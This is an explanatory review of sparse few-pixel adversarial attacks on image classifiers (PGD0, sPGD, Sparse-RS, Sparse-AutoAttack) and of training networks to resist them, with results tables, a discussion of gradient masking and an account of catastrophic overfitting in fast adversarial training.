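When the projection restores a pixel, it erases the progress made on that pixel. Suppose PGD0 attacks a grey picture with a budget of one pixel and has already changed pixel A by 0.5. Changing pixel B would do more damage, but each step moves it by only 0.15. After one step, $\phi$ is 0.0225 for B and still about 0.25 for A, so the projection restores B, which starts from zero again at the next step. B can only replace A if a single step moves it further than A has moved in total. PGD0 can therefore run for thousands of steps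 without ever switching to B. This doesn't happen in a convex set such as the l-infinity ball, because the projection only trims each value, so small changes add up.

Longer steps would let the attack include B, but it would then select which pixels to change using a single gradient. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it may not predict what happens when the attack turns black pixels white.

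This weakness hardly showed in the first tests. On ordinary networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found PGD0 more effective than SparseFool, a white-box attack that limits the l1 size of the perturbation to try to change few pixels. PGD0 was the most effective attack they tried on MNIST when four or more pixels could be changed. It did worse on larger pictures. With 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of pictures, SparseFool on 49.4%, and CornerSearch, a black-box attack from the same paper, on 64.0%.

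CornerSearch tries every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, where every channel is 0 or 1, and ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they push the network toward a wrong answer. It then tries random combinations of the top-ranked changes. Since it never builds on an earlier combination, it can't get stuck on a poor one, but it needs many queries (runs of the network). The ranking alone takes more than 400,000 queries for an ImageNet image.

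### Choosing pixels and colours separately

Zhong and Liu's attack, sPGD, remembers what PGD0 throws away. It writes the perturbation as a product,

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $p$ holds a change for every value in the picture, $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in use and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The idea of the split comes from SAIF, an earlier white-box attack that updates the two parts by a different method.

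The only limit on $p$ is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. This resembles an l-infinity budget, so sPGD uses the steps that work well there:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_p)\big),$$

where $g_p$ is a gradient for $p$ and $\Pi$ clips the result to the permitted range. With $\alpha = 0.25$, four steps can take a channel from black to full brightness.

The mask is harder, because a gradient can't nudge a 0 gradually toward 1. For this reason sPGD keeps a continuous score $\tilde m_i$ for each pixel, improves the scores by gradient steps, and puts the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the mask:

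$$\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\,\frac{g_{\tilde m}}{\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2}, \qquad m = \text{top}_k\big(\sigma(\tilde m)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Picking the top $k$ has no useful derivative, since a slight change in the scores usually leaves the mask as it was. To get round this, sPGD ignores the picking step when it calculates the gradient, as if the mask were $\sigma(\tilde m)$ itself:

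$$g_{\tilde m} = \nabla_\delta L \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m),$$

summed over the three channels of each pixel. This is an approximation, but it lets a pixel outside the mask make progress. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and B gains 0.3 per step while A stays put, B replaces A at the fourth step. PGD0 would have set B back to zero each time.

That leaves the choice of $g_p$, for which Zhong and Liu use two versions:

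$$\nabla_\delta L \odot m \;\text{ (the sparse gradient)}, \qquad \nabla_\delta L \odot \sigma(\tilde m) \;\text{ (the unprojected gradient)}.$$

With a budget of 20 pixels, the sparse gradient changes only the 60 entries of $p$ that belong to pixels in the mask, while the unprojected gradient changes all 3,072. Each entry moves by the full $\alpha$, even if its pixel's score is low, because $\sigma$ is always positive and the update uses only the sign. A pixel that enters the mask later therefore already has a colour that the attack has been adjusting. Zhong and Liu consider the sparse gradient better at refining a given choice of pixels and the unprojected one better at exploring others, so they run the attack once with each.

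The mask can still get stuck, since the scores may change while their order stays the same. If the mask has not changed for three steps in a row and the network still classifies the image correctly, sPGD replaces all the scores with random ones but keeps the colours.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time and attacked a network that Jiang and colleagues had trained to resist l1 perturbations. The network classifies 76.2% of clean pictures correctly.

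| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| With the split into $p$ and $m$ | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask as well | 33.9% |
| With random restarts of the scores as well | 18.1% |

The split alone made the attack weaker. The improvement came from the scores and the restarts, which both help the attack switch pixels. Part of the gap is due to the weak baseline, because PGD0 with five restarts and additional runs aimed at particular wrong classes reduced the same network's accuracy to 37.1%. That is still twice the accuracy that sPGD left. The result doesn't depend on careful tuning, since varying $\alpha$ between 1/16 and 1 kept the final accuracy between 18.1% and 19.6%, and varying $\beta$ by the same factor kept it between 18.1% and 21.0%. But these results come from one network, on which gradients happen to be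 a good guide.

### Random search

Sparse-RS, developed by Croce and colleagues, needs no gradients. It starts by overwriting $k$ random pixels, each with a random extreme colour. At every query, the search swaps some of these pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and runs the network on the result. It keeps the swap if the score of the correct class has dropped relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong class, and otherwise undoes it. The search swaps many pixels at first and only a few later on. Every candidate has exactly $k$ overwritten pixels, so no projection is needed.

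The paper includes a calculation of how long this takes against a linear classifier with $d$ inputs that are all 0 or 1, if each query swaps one input. Suppose that any $k$ of the $m$ most damaging inputs would do, and that the search already has $i$ of them. A swap brings in another if it removes one of the $k-i$ useless inputs and adds one of the $m-i$ missing ones, which has probability

$$\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}.$$

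Adding up the average waiting times gives the expected number of queries,

$$k(d-k)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and a budget of 20, random search takes about 850 queries to find 20 of the 100 most damaging inputs, but about 32,000 to find exactly the 20 most damaging. It therefore finds a good perturbation much sooner than the best one. Attacking a real network is more complicated, because pixels interact and the attack must also choose their colours.

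A well-chosen perturbation is enough to fool an undefended network. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled one ordinary ImageNet network on every picture, and half of the pictures took 25 queries or fewer. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS also did better than PGD0 on the two networks that Croce and colleagues attacked, although only PGD0 could use the networks' gradients. PGD0 raised their error to 87.0% and 81.2%, which is 11 and 15 percentage points less than Sparse-RS achieved.

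A strong black-box attack is also useful when gradients take too much computation, as with two MNIST classifiers by Schott and colleagues that solve a small optimization problem for each prediction. These classifiers seemed to resist several kinds of perturbation at once. Under the black-box attack that Schott and colleagues used, which could change 12 pixels, they kept accuracies of 69% and 77%. Sparse-RS reduced these to 45% and 49% on a sample of 100 images.

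### Combining the attacks

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs sPGD with the unprojected gradient, then sPGD with the sparse gradient, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Once an attack makes the network misclassify an image, that image counts as not robust and the remaining attacks skip it. Zhong and Liu modelled sAA on AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for l-infinity and l2, but left out several refinements, such as adaptive step sizes, because they didn't help with l0.

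They timed the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a single V100 graphics processor, against a network trained on sparse attacks:

| Attack | What it uses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD, sparse gradient | gradients | 42 |
| sPGD, unprojected gradient | gradients | 45 |
| Sparse-RS | outputs | 59 |
| SparseFool | gradients | 92 |
| SAIF | gradients | 122 |
| sAA | both | 148 |
| CornerSearch | outputs | 604 |
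| PGD0 | gradients | 750 |

At that rate, sAA needs about 25 hours for the full test set of 10,000 pictures. It is faster on weak networks, where the first attack succeeds on most pictures. Zhong and Liu gave PGD0 up to 15,000 steps per picture to try to make it work, and its time reflects this.

The two kinds of attack differ most when they run for few iterations. Below about 1,000 iterations, sPGD is much stronger than Sparse-RS on nearly every network in the comparison, and below 100, Sparse-RS is almost ineffective. Adversarial training has time for only about 20 iterations per image, so it has to use a gradient-based attack such as sPGD.

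### When random search beats gradients

An attacker who has a network's gradients can always ignore them, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a random search still fools the network more often than a gradient attack does, the gradients are misleading. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the network look more robust than it is to anyone who tests it only with gradient attacks.

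In Croce and Hein's early results, PGD0 was the stronger attack on an ordinary MNIST network with a budget of 15 pixels. It reduced accuracy to 3.6%, while CornerSearch reduced it to 9.2%. On a network they had trained on PGD0's perturbations, CornerSearch was stronger, with accuracy at 39.8% compared with 74.6% under PGD0. Training had made the network much better at resisting PGD0 but only somewhat better at resisting sparse changes in general.

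Zhong and Liu found the same pattern with stronger attacks. These are robust accuracies at 20 pixels for three CIFAR-10 networks trained on other kinds of perturbation:

| Network trained against | Sparse-RS | sPGD, sparse gradient | sPGD, unprojected gradient | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| l2 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| l1 | 24.6% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |

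Gradient-based attacks are clearly stronger than random search on the l2 and l1 networks. On the l-infinity network, random search is slightly stronger, and the ensemble is stronger than any single attack because each attack succeeds on some pictures where the others fail. A network trained with sPGD itself (sAT) still classifies about 75% of pictures correctly under either version of sPGD, but only 36.2% under the random search Sparse-RS.

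Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the shape of the l0 set, since the projection often moves an attack in a different direction from its gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because the set is the same for every network, yet sPGD does better than random search on some networks and almost 40 points worse on another. Training against sPGD probably also makes a network resistant to the particular perturbations that sPGD finds in a few steps, as happened with PGD0 on MNIST.

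### Why every figure is an upper bound

The sAT network has a robust accuracy of 36.2% under both sAA and Sparse-RS alone. On the network trained with sTRADES, the version that uses the TRADES loss, adding sPGD changes the result by 0.1 points. So on the networks whose robustness is most in question, this ensemble of three attacks gives nearly the same result as Sparse-RS alone.

Zhong and Liu report that accuracy under Sparse-RS was still falling after 10,000 iterations, when they stopped because a longer search would take too much computation. There are about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their colours. The search also uses only extreme colours, so it would miss a perturbation that works only with intermediate ones.

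Networks on which both kinds of attack work give a rough idea of how much Sparse-RS can overstate robustness. On the l1-trained network in the table, its estimate was 7.8 points higher than sAA's. The gap tends to grow with the budget. On another l1-trained network, accuracy under Sparse-RS was 3.9 points higher than under sPGD at 10 pixels and 7.1 points higher at 20. The sAT network would still be well ahead of the l1-trained ones if Sparse-RS overstated its robustness by a similar amount, but nobody knows the size of that error because no second attack works well enough on the sAT network to reveal it.

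### A test by another group

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran other attacks on two networks that Zhong's group had trained against sparse perturbations, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES. These attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each picture, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD0 needs a new run for each. Their l0 ensemble uses 8,500 of its 12,000 queries per picture for σ-zero, a gradient-based sparse attack by Cinà and colleagues, and the rest for two older gradient-based attacks.

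Each network's score is the area under its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best result on each image from any network in the comparison. Among 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained on sparse perturbations with TRADES scored highest for l0, at 72.2%. A network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together came second (64.6%), and one trained on l1 alone came third (63.4%). The other network trained on sparse perturbations came fourth (56.8%).

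This gives some independent support for the TRADES version. The result for the other version is surprising, because it had been far more robust than l1-trained networks under sAA. But the two tests measure different things. Scionis and colleagues count each colour channel separately, which favours l1-trained networks, and their score covers all budgets instead of only 20 pixels. They don't report l0 robust accuracy at a fixed budget that could be compared with the sAA figures.

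Their results also show that sparse-trained networks are unusually hard to evaluate. For each network, they compared the ensemble with the best result that all their attacks could achieve with 1,000 queries per run. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble reached 91.1% and 92.5% of that best result on the two sparse-trained networks, and at least 95.8% on each of the other 28 networks in the study. At 12,000 queries, the percentages for the two sparse-trained networks were still the lowest, but both were above 98%.

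That last figure is weak evidence of how close the attacks came to the true minimum, because the pool contains only gradient-based attacks and omits both Sparse-RS and newer black-box searches such as BruSLeAttack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such a pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. On the sAT network, gradient attacks had missed more than half of the successful perturbations that random search found, so the sparse-trained networks may rank highly partly because the attacks in the pool missed perturbations in the same way.

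## Training against few-pixel attacks

Zhong and Liu train networks against sparse attacks with two methods, sAT and sTRADES, which both run the sPGD attack in every training step. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 pixels, an sTRADES network classifies 61.7% of the test images correctly under sAA, and an sAT network classifies 36.2% correctly. Networks trained with the older attack PGD0 classify only 2.4% or 4.5% correctly. Much of the difference comes from a few choices about how to run the attack during training.

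### The attack inside the training loop

For each batch of pictures, sPGD looks for a perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes the network's loss large. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$L(f(x+\delta^*),\,y) \;\text{ in sAT}, \qquad L(f(x),\,y) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta^*)\big) \;\text{ in sTRADES}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the TRADES penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight. sAT trains the network only on attacked images, while sTRADES also uses clean ones. Both methods find $\delta^*$ by maximizing the ordinary loss on the correct label, so sTRADES uses the divergence only to train the network, not to find the attack.

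Training with sPGD is slow, even with only 20 steps per picture. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that training on a single graphics processor took a little over five hours for CIFAR-10 with either method, and about two weeks for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture. This saves time and keeps sAT from collapsing. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule and trained with a budget of 40 pixels, the network suffered catastrophic overfitting, resisting the attack used in training but failing against stronger ones. With a budget of 120 pixels, training diverged. They found that stopping early keeps the gradients from becoming too large. A picture that has only just crossed the decision boundary has a moderate loss, whereas running all 20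 steps can make the loss, and therefore the next update to the network, much larger.

### What the other choices contribute

Zhong and Liu varied three more settings, each time training an sTRADES network on CIFAR-10 and testing it with sAA at 20 pixels.

Training picks the sparse or the unprojected gradient at random for each batch, because running both versions of sPGD on every picture would double the computation. Networks trained with only the sparse gradient reached 41.5%, and those trained with only the unprojected gradient reached 39.4%. Switching between the two every five epochs gave 51.5%, and choosing at random for each batch gave 61.7%. A likely reason is that a network trained against one version of the attack for several epochs adapts to it and loses some of its robustness to the other.

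Another setting is how many steps the mask may stay unchanged before sPGD restarts by replacing the mask's scores with random ones. The limit is three steps in testing, but the training attack has only 20 steps, so restarting that often leaves little time to improve any one choice of pixels. Raising the limit to ten, which allows at most one useful restart, increased robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%. A limit of 20, which in practice rules out restarts, gave 60.0%. Restarts help a long attack a great deal, but a training attack can do almost as well without them.

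The number of pixels the attack may change during training matters most. Zhong and Liu set it higher than in the test attack, an idea they took from work on l1 perturbations.

| Pixels the attack may change in training | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% |
| 40 | 39.7% |
| 80 | 54.5% |
| 120 | 61.7% |
| 160 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 55.5% |

A short attack is bad at finding the most damaging pixels, and a larger budget partly makes up for this. Suppose 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are the most damaging. A random choice of 20 pixels includes 0.4 of them on average, and a random choice of 120 includes 2.3. sPGD chooses better than at random, but the same effect appears in practice. Zhong and colleagues found that perturbations from training attacks with larger budgets overlapped more with the pixels that sAA changes at a budget of 20. Beyond 120 pixels, the training task seems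 to become too hard for the extra coverage to help.

The table also helps explain the lead over PGD0. With a training budget of 20 pixels, sTRADES reached 34.0%, compared with 4.5% for TRADES with PGD0. Zhong and Liu trained the PGD0 networks with the settings Croce and Hein published in 2019, and they don't mention enlarging the budget. If they didn't enlarge it, 34.0% against 4.5% is the fairer comparison of the two attacks, and the other 28 points of the lead come from the larger budget, which might also have helped a PGD0 network.

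Zhong and Liu compared these settings using the same measure they then used to compare the finished network with its rivals, so 61.7% is probably slightly too high. The differences between 61.7%, 60.2% and 60.0% may mean nothing, but the larger gaps are too big for this bias to matter.

### Other budgets and other pictures

The next table gives robust accuracy under sAA, with accuracy on clean pictures in brackets. Each CIFAR-10 row describes networks trained for that budget.

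| Pictures and test budget | Undefended | PGD0 | PGD0 with TRADES | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 0.5% (93.9%) | 15.1% (85.8%) | 13.9% (90.6%) | 57.4% (86.4%) | 71.6% (89.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, 15 pixels | 0.0% (93.9%) | 5.6% (83.7%) | 7.1% (90.5%) | 37.6% (80.9%) | 63.7% (90.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 0.0% (93.9%) | 2.4% (77.5%) | 4.5% (90.0%) | 36.2% (84.5%) | 61.7% (89.8%) |
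| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 0.1% (74.3%) | 6.5% (66.1%) | 10.2% (70.7%) | 41.6% (67.0%) | 50.2% (70.9%) |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 0.0% (83.0%) | 1.8% (76.0%) | – | 61.2% (86.2%) | 75.8% (84.8%) |
| GTSRB, 600 pixels | 0.3% (99.9%) | 0.0% (99.8%) | – | 85.4% (99.8%) | – |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs. The robust networks for the two CIFAR sets are PreActResNet-18s, a common 18-layer design, and Zhong and Liu tested them on all 10,000 test images. For ImageNet-100 and GTSRB, they used the deeper ResNet-34 and attacked 500 images, so a score of 61.2% has a sampling error of about four points either way. The sTRADES result for ImageNet-100 comes from the 2025 paper.

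sTRADES is more robust than sAT wherever the table has both. The sAT results on CIFAR-10 are also erratic. A network trained and tested at 15 pixels should do clearly better than one trained and tested at 20, since its task is easier, but it gained only 1.4 points of robust accuracy and had lower clean accuracy. Zhong and Liu acknowledge that sAT training is relatively unstable, and this is why they studied the training settings on sTRADES alone.

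The pixel budgets are hard to compare across datasets because the pictures differ in size. Twenty pixels are 2.0% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but 200 pixels are only 0.4% of an ImageNet-100 picture, which is 224 pixels square. Zhong and Liu resized the traffic signs, which vary from 15 to 250 pixels across, to 224 pixels square, so 600 pixels are 1.2% of each picture. Traffic signs are also easier to classify, with clean accuracies close to 100%, so the 85.4% there doesn't mean that sAT works better on them than on CIFAR-10.

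Zhong and Liu also show a few attacks that still succeed against the ImageNet-100 sAT network. The changed pixels lie mostly on the object itself, and the network confuses similar classes, mistaking a mud turtle for a box turtle or a quail for a partridge. In their examples for the undefended network, it mistakes a great white shark for a tench and a frilled lizard for a hornbill. This fits the idea that the trained network relies more on the object and less on isolated spots, but there are only a handful of examples, and some of the undefended network's mistakes are just as mild, such as mistaking a hen for a cock.

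### The cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, sTRADES lowers clean accuracy from 93.9% to 89.8%. Clean accuracy stays within half a point across test budgets of 10, 15 and 20 pixels. TRADES with PGD0 gives similar clean accuracy, 90.0%, but almost no robustness. Using better sparse attacks in training therefore raised robust accuracy by 57 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. sAT lowers clean accuracy more than sTRADES does, probably because its training loss contains no clean pictures.

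On ImageNet-100, by contrast, adversarial training seems to raise accuracy on clean pictures. The sAT network classifies 86.2% of them correctly and the undefended network 83.0%, a difference of 16 pictures out of 500. If the two networks were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Real networks tend to fail on the same pictures, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. The sTRADES network also classifies nine more pictures correctly than the undefended one.

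If the gain is real, the attacked pictures may work as data augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random so that the network memorizes them less. Overwriting a few patches or pixels forces a network to use the rest of the picture. On ImageNet-100, the sAT attack changed up to 1,200 pixels in training, or 2.4% of the picture. On CIFAR-10, it changed up to 120 pixels, or 11.7%, which may do more harm than good. Another possible explanation is that the undefended network had a worse training schedule. A comparison with an undefended network trained on random pixel changes would help separate these explanations.

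Making a model robust to sparse attacks does not seem to reduce its clean accuracy much on these datasets. Delgosha and colleagues found the same for their artificial task, where the drop in clean accuracy disappears as the number of features grows.

### Whether "state of the art" is fair

Zhong and Liu write that their network shows state-of-the-art robustness against various sparse attacks. This claim depends on which networks they compared it with. At 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, they compared sAT and sTRADES with an undefended network, two networks trained with PGD0, and ten that other groups had trained against l-infinity, l2 or l1 attacks. The two PGD0 networks ranked below all ten. The most robust network after sAT and sTRADES was trained against l1 attacks and reached 16.9%, almost 45 percentage points below sTRADES.

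The competition was weak, however, because ten of the rival networks had been trained for a different task. The l1 networks were trained for the most similar task, but with an l1 budget of 12. Changing 20 pixels can give an l1 size of 60, and changing 120 pixels, as the training attack does, can give 360. The comparison included no l1 network trained with a budget of that order. Such a network might do much better against 20-pixel attacks, or it might fail to train at all.

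The comparison also leaves out Beliaev and colleagues, who had combined truncation with training on Sparse-RS attacks two years earlier. Zhong and Liu report that training with other white-box sparse attacks, or with Sparse-RS limited to 20 queries, gave trivial robustness, but they give no figures for these. The comparison favoured the competing networks in some respects, since several of the l-infinity and l2 networks were much larger and some had been trained on additional generated images.

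A further worry is that Zhong and Liu wrote both the defence and the white-box part of the test. These are the results of every attack on the sTRADES network at 20 pixels:

| Attack | What it uses | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.8% |
| SparseFool | gradients | 88.3% |
| PGD0 | gradients | 86.1% |
| SAIF | gradients | 84.9% |
| sPGD, sparse gradient | gradients | 84.6% |
| sPGD, unprojected gradient | gradients | 81.7% |
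| CornerSearch (1,000 pictures) | outputs | 69.9% |
| Sparse-RS | outputs | 61.8% |

Every gradient-based attack does worse than both gradient-free attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Zhong and Liu deserve credit for including the gradient-free attacks, because white-box attacks alone would have given a robust accuracy above 80%. The 61.7% figure depends almost entirely on Sparse-RS, a random search that another group designed and that Zhong and Liu retuned to make it stronger. The test therefore doesn't favour their defence, but the figure comes from a single search that had not converged.

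A better attack would overturn the ranking on CIFAR-10 only if it fooled the sTRADES network on almost three quarters of the pictures where Sparse-RS failed. Sparse-RS would then have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by about 45 percentage points, compared with about eight for the l1-trained networks, so this is unlikely but not ruled out. One check that takes little compute would be to craft sparse perturbations on a different network and apply them to the sTRADES network, which avoids its misleading gradients. Zhong and Liu tried such transfers only between undefended networks.

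The ImageNet-100 and GTSRB results are much less reliable, because random search is weaker on large pictures. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024), the conference version of the study, includes an l1-trained network for ImageNet-100 whose accuracy was 50.2% under Sparse-RS and 18.6% under sPGD. On GTSRB, the PGD0-trained network kept 37.6% under Sparse-RS and 0% under sPGD. Random search overstated robustness by more than 30 points on both networks. On the ImageNet-100 sAT network, sPGD left 78.0%, Sparse-RS 61.4% and the whole ensemble 61.2%, so the final figure again comes almost entirely from random search. Since random search can be badly wrong on pictures this large, the true accuracy could be far below 61.2%.

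SAIF, an older gradient attack that is not part of sAA, reduced the same network's accuracy to 69.0%, nine points lower than sPGD did. This is an exception to Zhong and Liu's statement that sPGD is always the best white-box attack, and it would be expected if the network had learned to resist sPGD in particular. The GTSRB result is better supported, because Sparse-RS and the better version of sPGD left similar accuracies, 88.4% and 88.6%, and each fooled some pictures that the other did not.

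In 2024, "state of the art" fairly described how sTRADES ranked among the networks compared on CIFAR-10. The ranking is supported by an independent test by Scionis and colleagues, where a network trained on sparse perturbations with TRADES came first for l0. However, they used only gradient-based attacks.

### A higher score from the same group

The 61.7% is no longer the highest published score. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues added two techniques to sTRADES and reached 65.5% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. One is self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces each picture's fixed label with a running average of the network's own predictions. The other, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the training pictures before the attack starts. The attack still takes 20 steps. (Their one-step method, Fast-LS-l0, comes close to this at a fraction of the cost.)

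The additions raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, so their value depends on how often inputs are attacked. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 7.6 points on clean images and rose by 3.8 points on attacked ones. The new network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than two thirds of its inputs are attacked. The last column gives this break-even share for each dataset.

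| Pictures and test budget | sTRADES: clean, robust | With both additions: clean, robust | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 89.8%, 61.7% | 82.2%, 65.5% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 70.9%, 50.2% | 63.8%, 55.3% | 58% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 84.8%, 75.8% | 82.4%, 77.8% | 55% |
| GTSRB, 12 pixels | 97.8%, 67.4% | 95.6%, 75.2% | 22% |

For GTSRB, the 2025 paper uses the smaller PreActResNet-18 and a budget of 12 pixels. On a picture 32 pixels square, that would be the same share as 600 pixels in the earlier test. sAT's accuracy under attack was only 43.2%, compared with 85.4% before, so results on the same dataset can depend heavily on the network and the size of the pictures. With both additions, sAT reached 77.6%, slightly more than sTRADES, so sTRADES is not always the better choice. sAT's clean accuracy stayed at 98.4%.

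The new CIFAR-10 score is also easier to trust than the old one, because two different kinds of attack now give roughly similar results. On the original sTRADES network, accuracy was 20 points higher under the stronger version of sPGD than under Sparse-RS. On the new network, the gap is six points (72.2% under sPGD and 66.1% under Sparse-RS). sPGD also succeeds on a few images where Sparse-RS fails, which lowers accuracy under the ensemble to 65.5%. The gradients that sPGD follows are still somewhat misleading, but much less than before.

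## Why cheap training fails on sparse attacks, and what repairs it

Most of the five hours that sAT or sTRADES needs on CIFAR-10 is spent on the training attack. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does each parameter update. Training with a 20-step attack therefore requires 21 pairs of passes per batch, while training with a one-step attack requires two. However, switching to one step without other changes greatly reduces robustness. Zhong, Huang and Liu tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, the conference version of their 2025 paper. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 61.7% to 31.0% with sTRADES and from 36.2% to 0.0% with sAT.

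### How one-step training collapses

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 with the fast gradient sign method, and robust accuracy ended at 0% whenever the attack's step size exceeded 11/255. The collapse is usually sudden. In a CIFAR-10 example from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under ten-step PGD drops sharply around epoch 13, while accuracy under the one-step training attack rises sharply. Wong, Rice and Kolter suggest running a five-step PGD attack on one batch after every epoch and stopping training if accuracy against it suddenly drops.

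A one-step attack measures the gradient of the loss at the starting point and moves the full distance in that direction. This works if the loss keeps rising all the way. If the loss peaks halfway and then falls, the attack lands where the loss is low and training has nothing to correct, even though a perturbation half as long would fool the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, identify this local non-linearity as the main reason for the collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes gradients that point in different directions at different points within the budget.

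He, Li and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The attack uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to read. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse by modifying ordinary image datasets in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, and they say its mechanisms are poorly understood.

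The practical problem is nearly solved, at least for l-infinity attacks. In a CIFAR-100 comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the one-step method FGSM-PGI reached 26.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. Multi-step training reached 26.9% but took more than two and a half times as long. One-step training can still collapse, as the new method proposed in the paper did late in training on CIFAR-100 when its main setting was too low.

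### Overfitting to sparse changes in l1

Training against l1 perturbations needs a good l1 attack. If pixel values had no limits, the best single step with an l1 budget of 12 would change one value by 12. Real pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so if they can move by 0.5 on average before reaching a limit, the same budget can push about 24 of them to a limit. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier attacks were weak because they didn't treat the pixel limits and the l1 budget as one joint constraint. The paper's attack, l1-APGD, projects each step exactly onto the set that satisfies both constraints and adapts its step size. Training with it produced the most l1-robust classifier reported at the time.

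Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training Against $l_1$ Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, then tried to make l1 training cheap, and found that it collapses more easily than l2 or l-infinity training. They attribute this to the step that the existing training methods shared:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\Big(\delta + \frac{\alpha}{K}\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)\odot \mathbf{1}_K\Big),$$

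where $\mathbf{1}_K$ is 1 for the $K$ values with the largest gradients and 0 for all others. One such step changes exactly $K$ values, by equal amounts. A network that trains only on changes of this type learns to resist them, and an attack that spreads the same l1 budget over more values still gets through.

Their replacement, Fast-EG-l1, steps along the whole gradient, as an l2 attack does, and then projects the result back into the l1 set. The projection shortens every change by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, so the number of changed values depends on the picture instead of being fixed in advance. Jiang and colleagues report that this one-step method trains without collapse and gives the best and most stable l1 robustness among methods that use similar compute.

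An l0 attack can't use the same remedy, because it has to concentrate its changes on a fixed number of pixels.

### The wrong pixels

Zhong and colleagues ran sAT with one-step sPGD at training budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and it collapsed at all three. Accuracy on clean images swung up and down throughout training, even near the end, whereas the l-infinity failure is a single sudden drop. Starting the attack from random noise did not help.

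They also tested eight methods that other groups had developed to prevent the collapse or speed up training, after searching thoroughly for the best settings for each. Five of them, including GradAlign, reached a robust accuracy of 0.1% or less at 20 pixels. Two others reached 8.9% and 14.1%. Only NuAT did well, with 51.9%. It penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures, much as TRADES does.

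If the l-infinity explanation applied here, the attack would be changing pixels by the wrong amount, and a fraction of the perturbation would fool the network. Zhong and colleagues checked this by adding only part of each 20-pixel perturbation to the picture. These are the accuracies of three collapsed networks:

| Pixels the attack may change in training | Clean picture | 20% of the change | 40% | 60% | 80% | Full change | sAA |
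|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

Accuracy falls by six to eight points at 20% of the one-step perturbation, so a few pictures fail for the l-infinity reason. But sAA fools the networks on every picture, and no fraction of the one-step perturbation comes close to that. The networks are also much more accurate on pictures with the full one-step perturbation than on clean ones. We would expect this from He and colleagues' explanation, since a network that can read the label from the perturbation does better when the perturbation is there.

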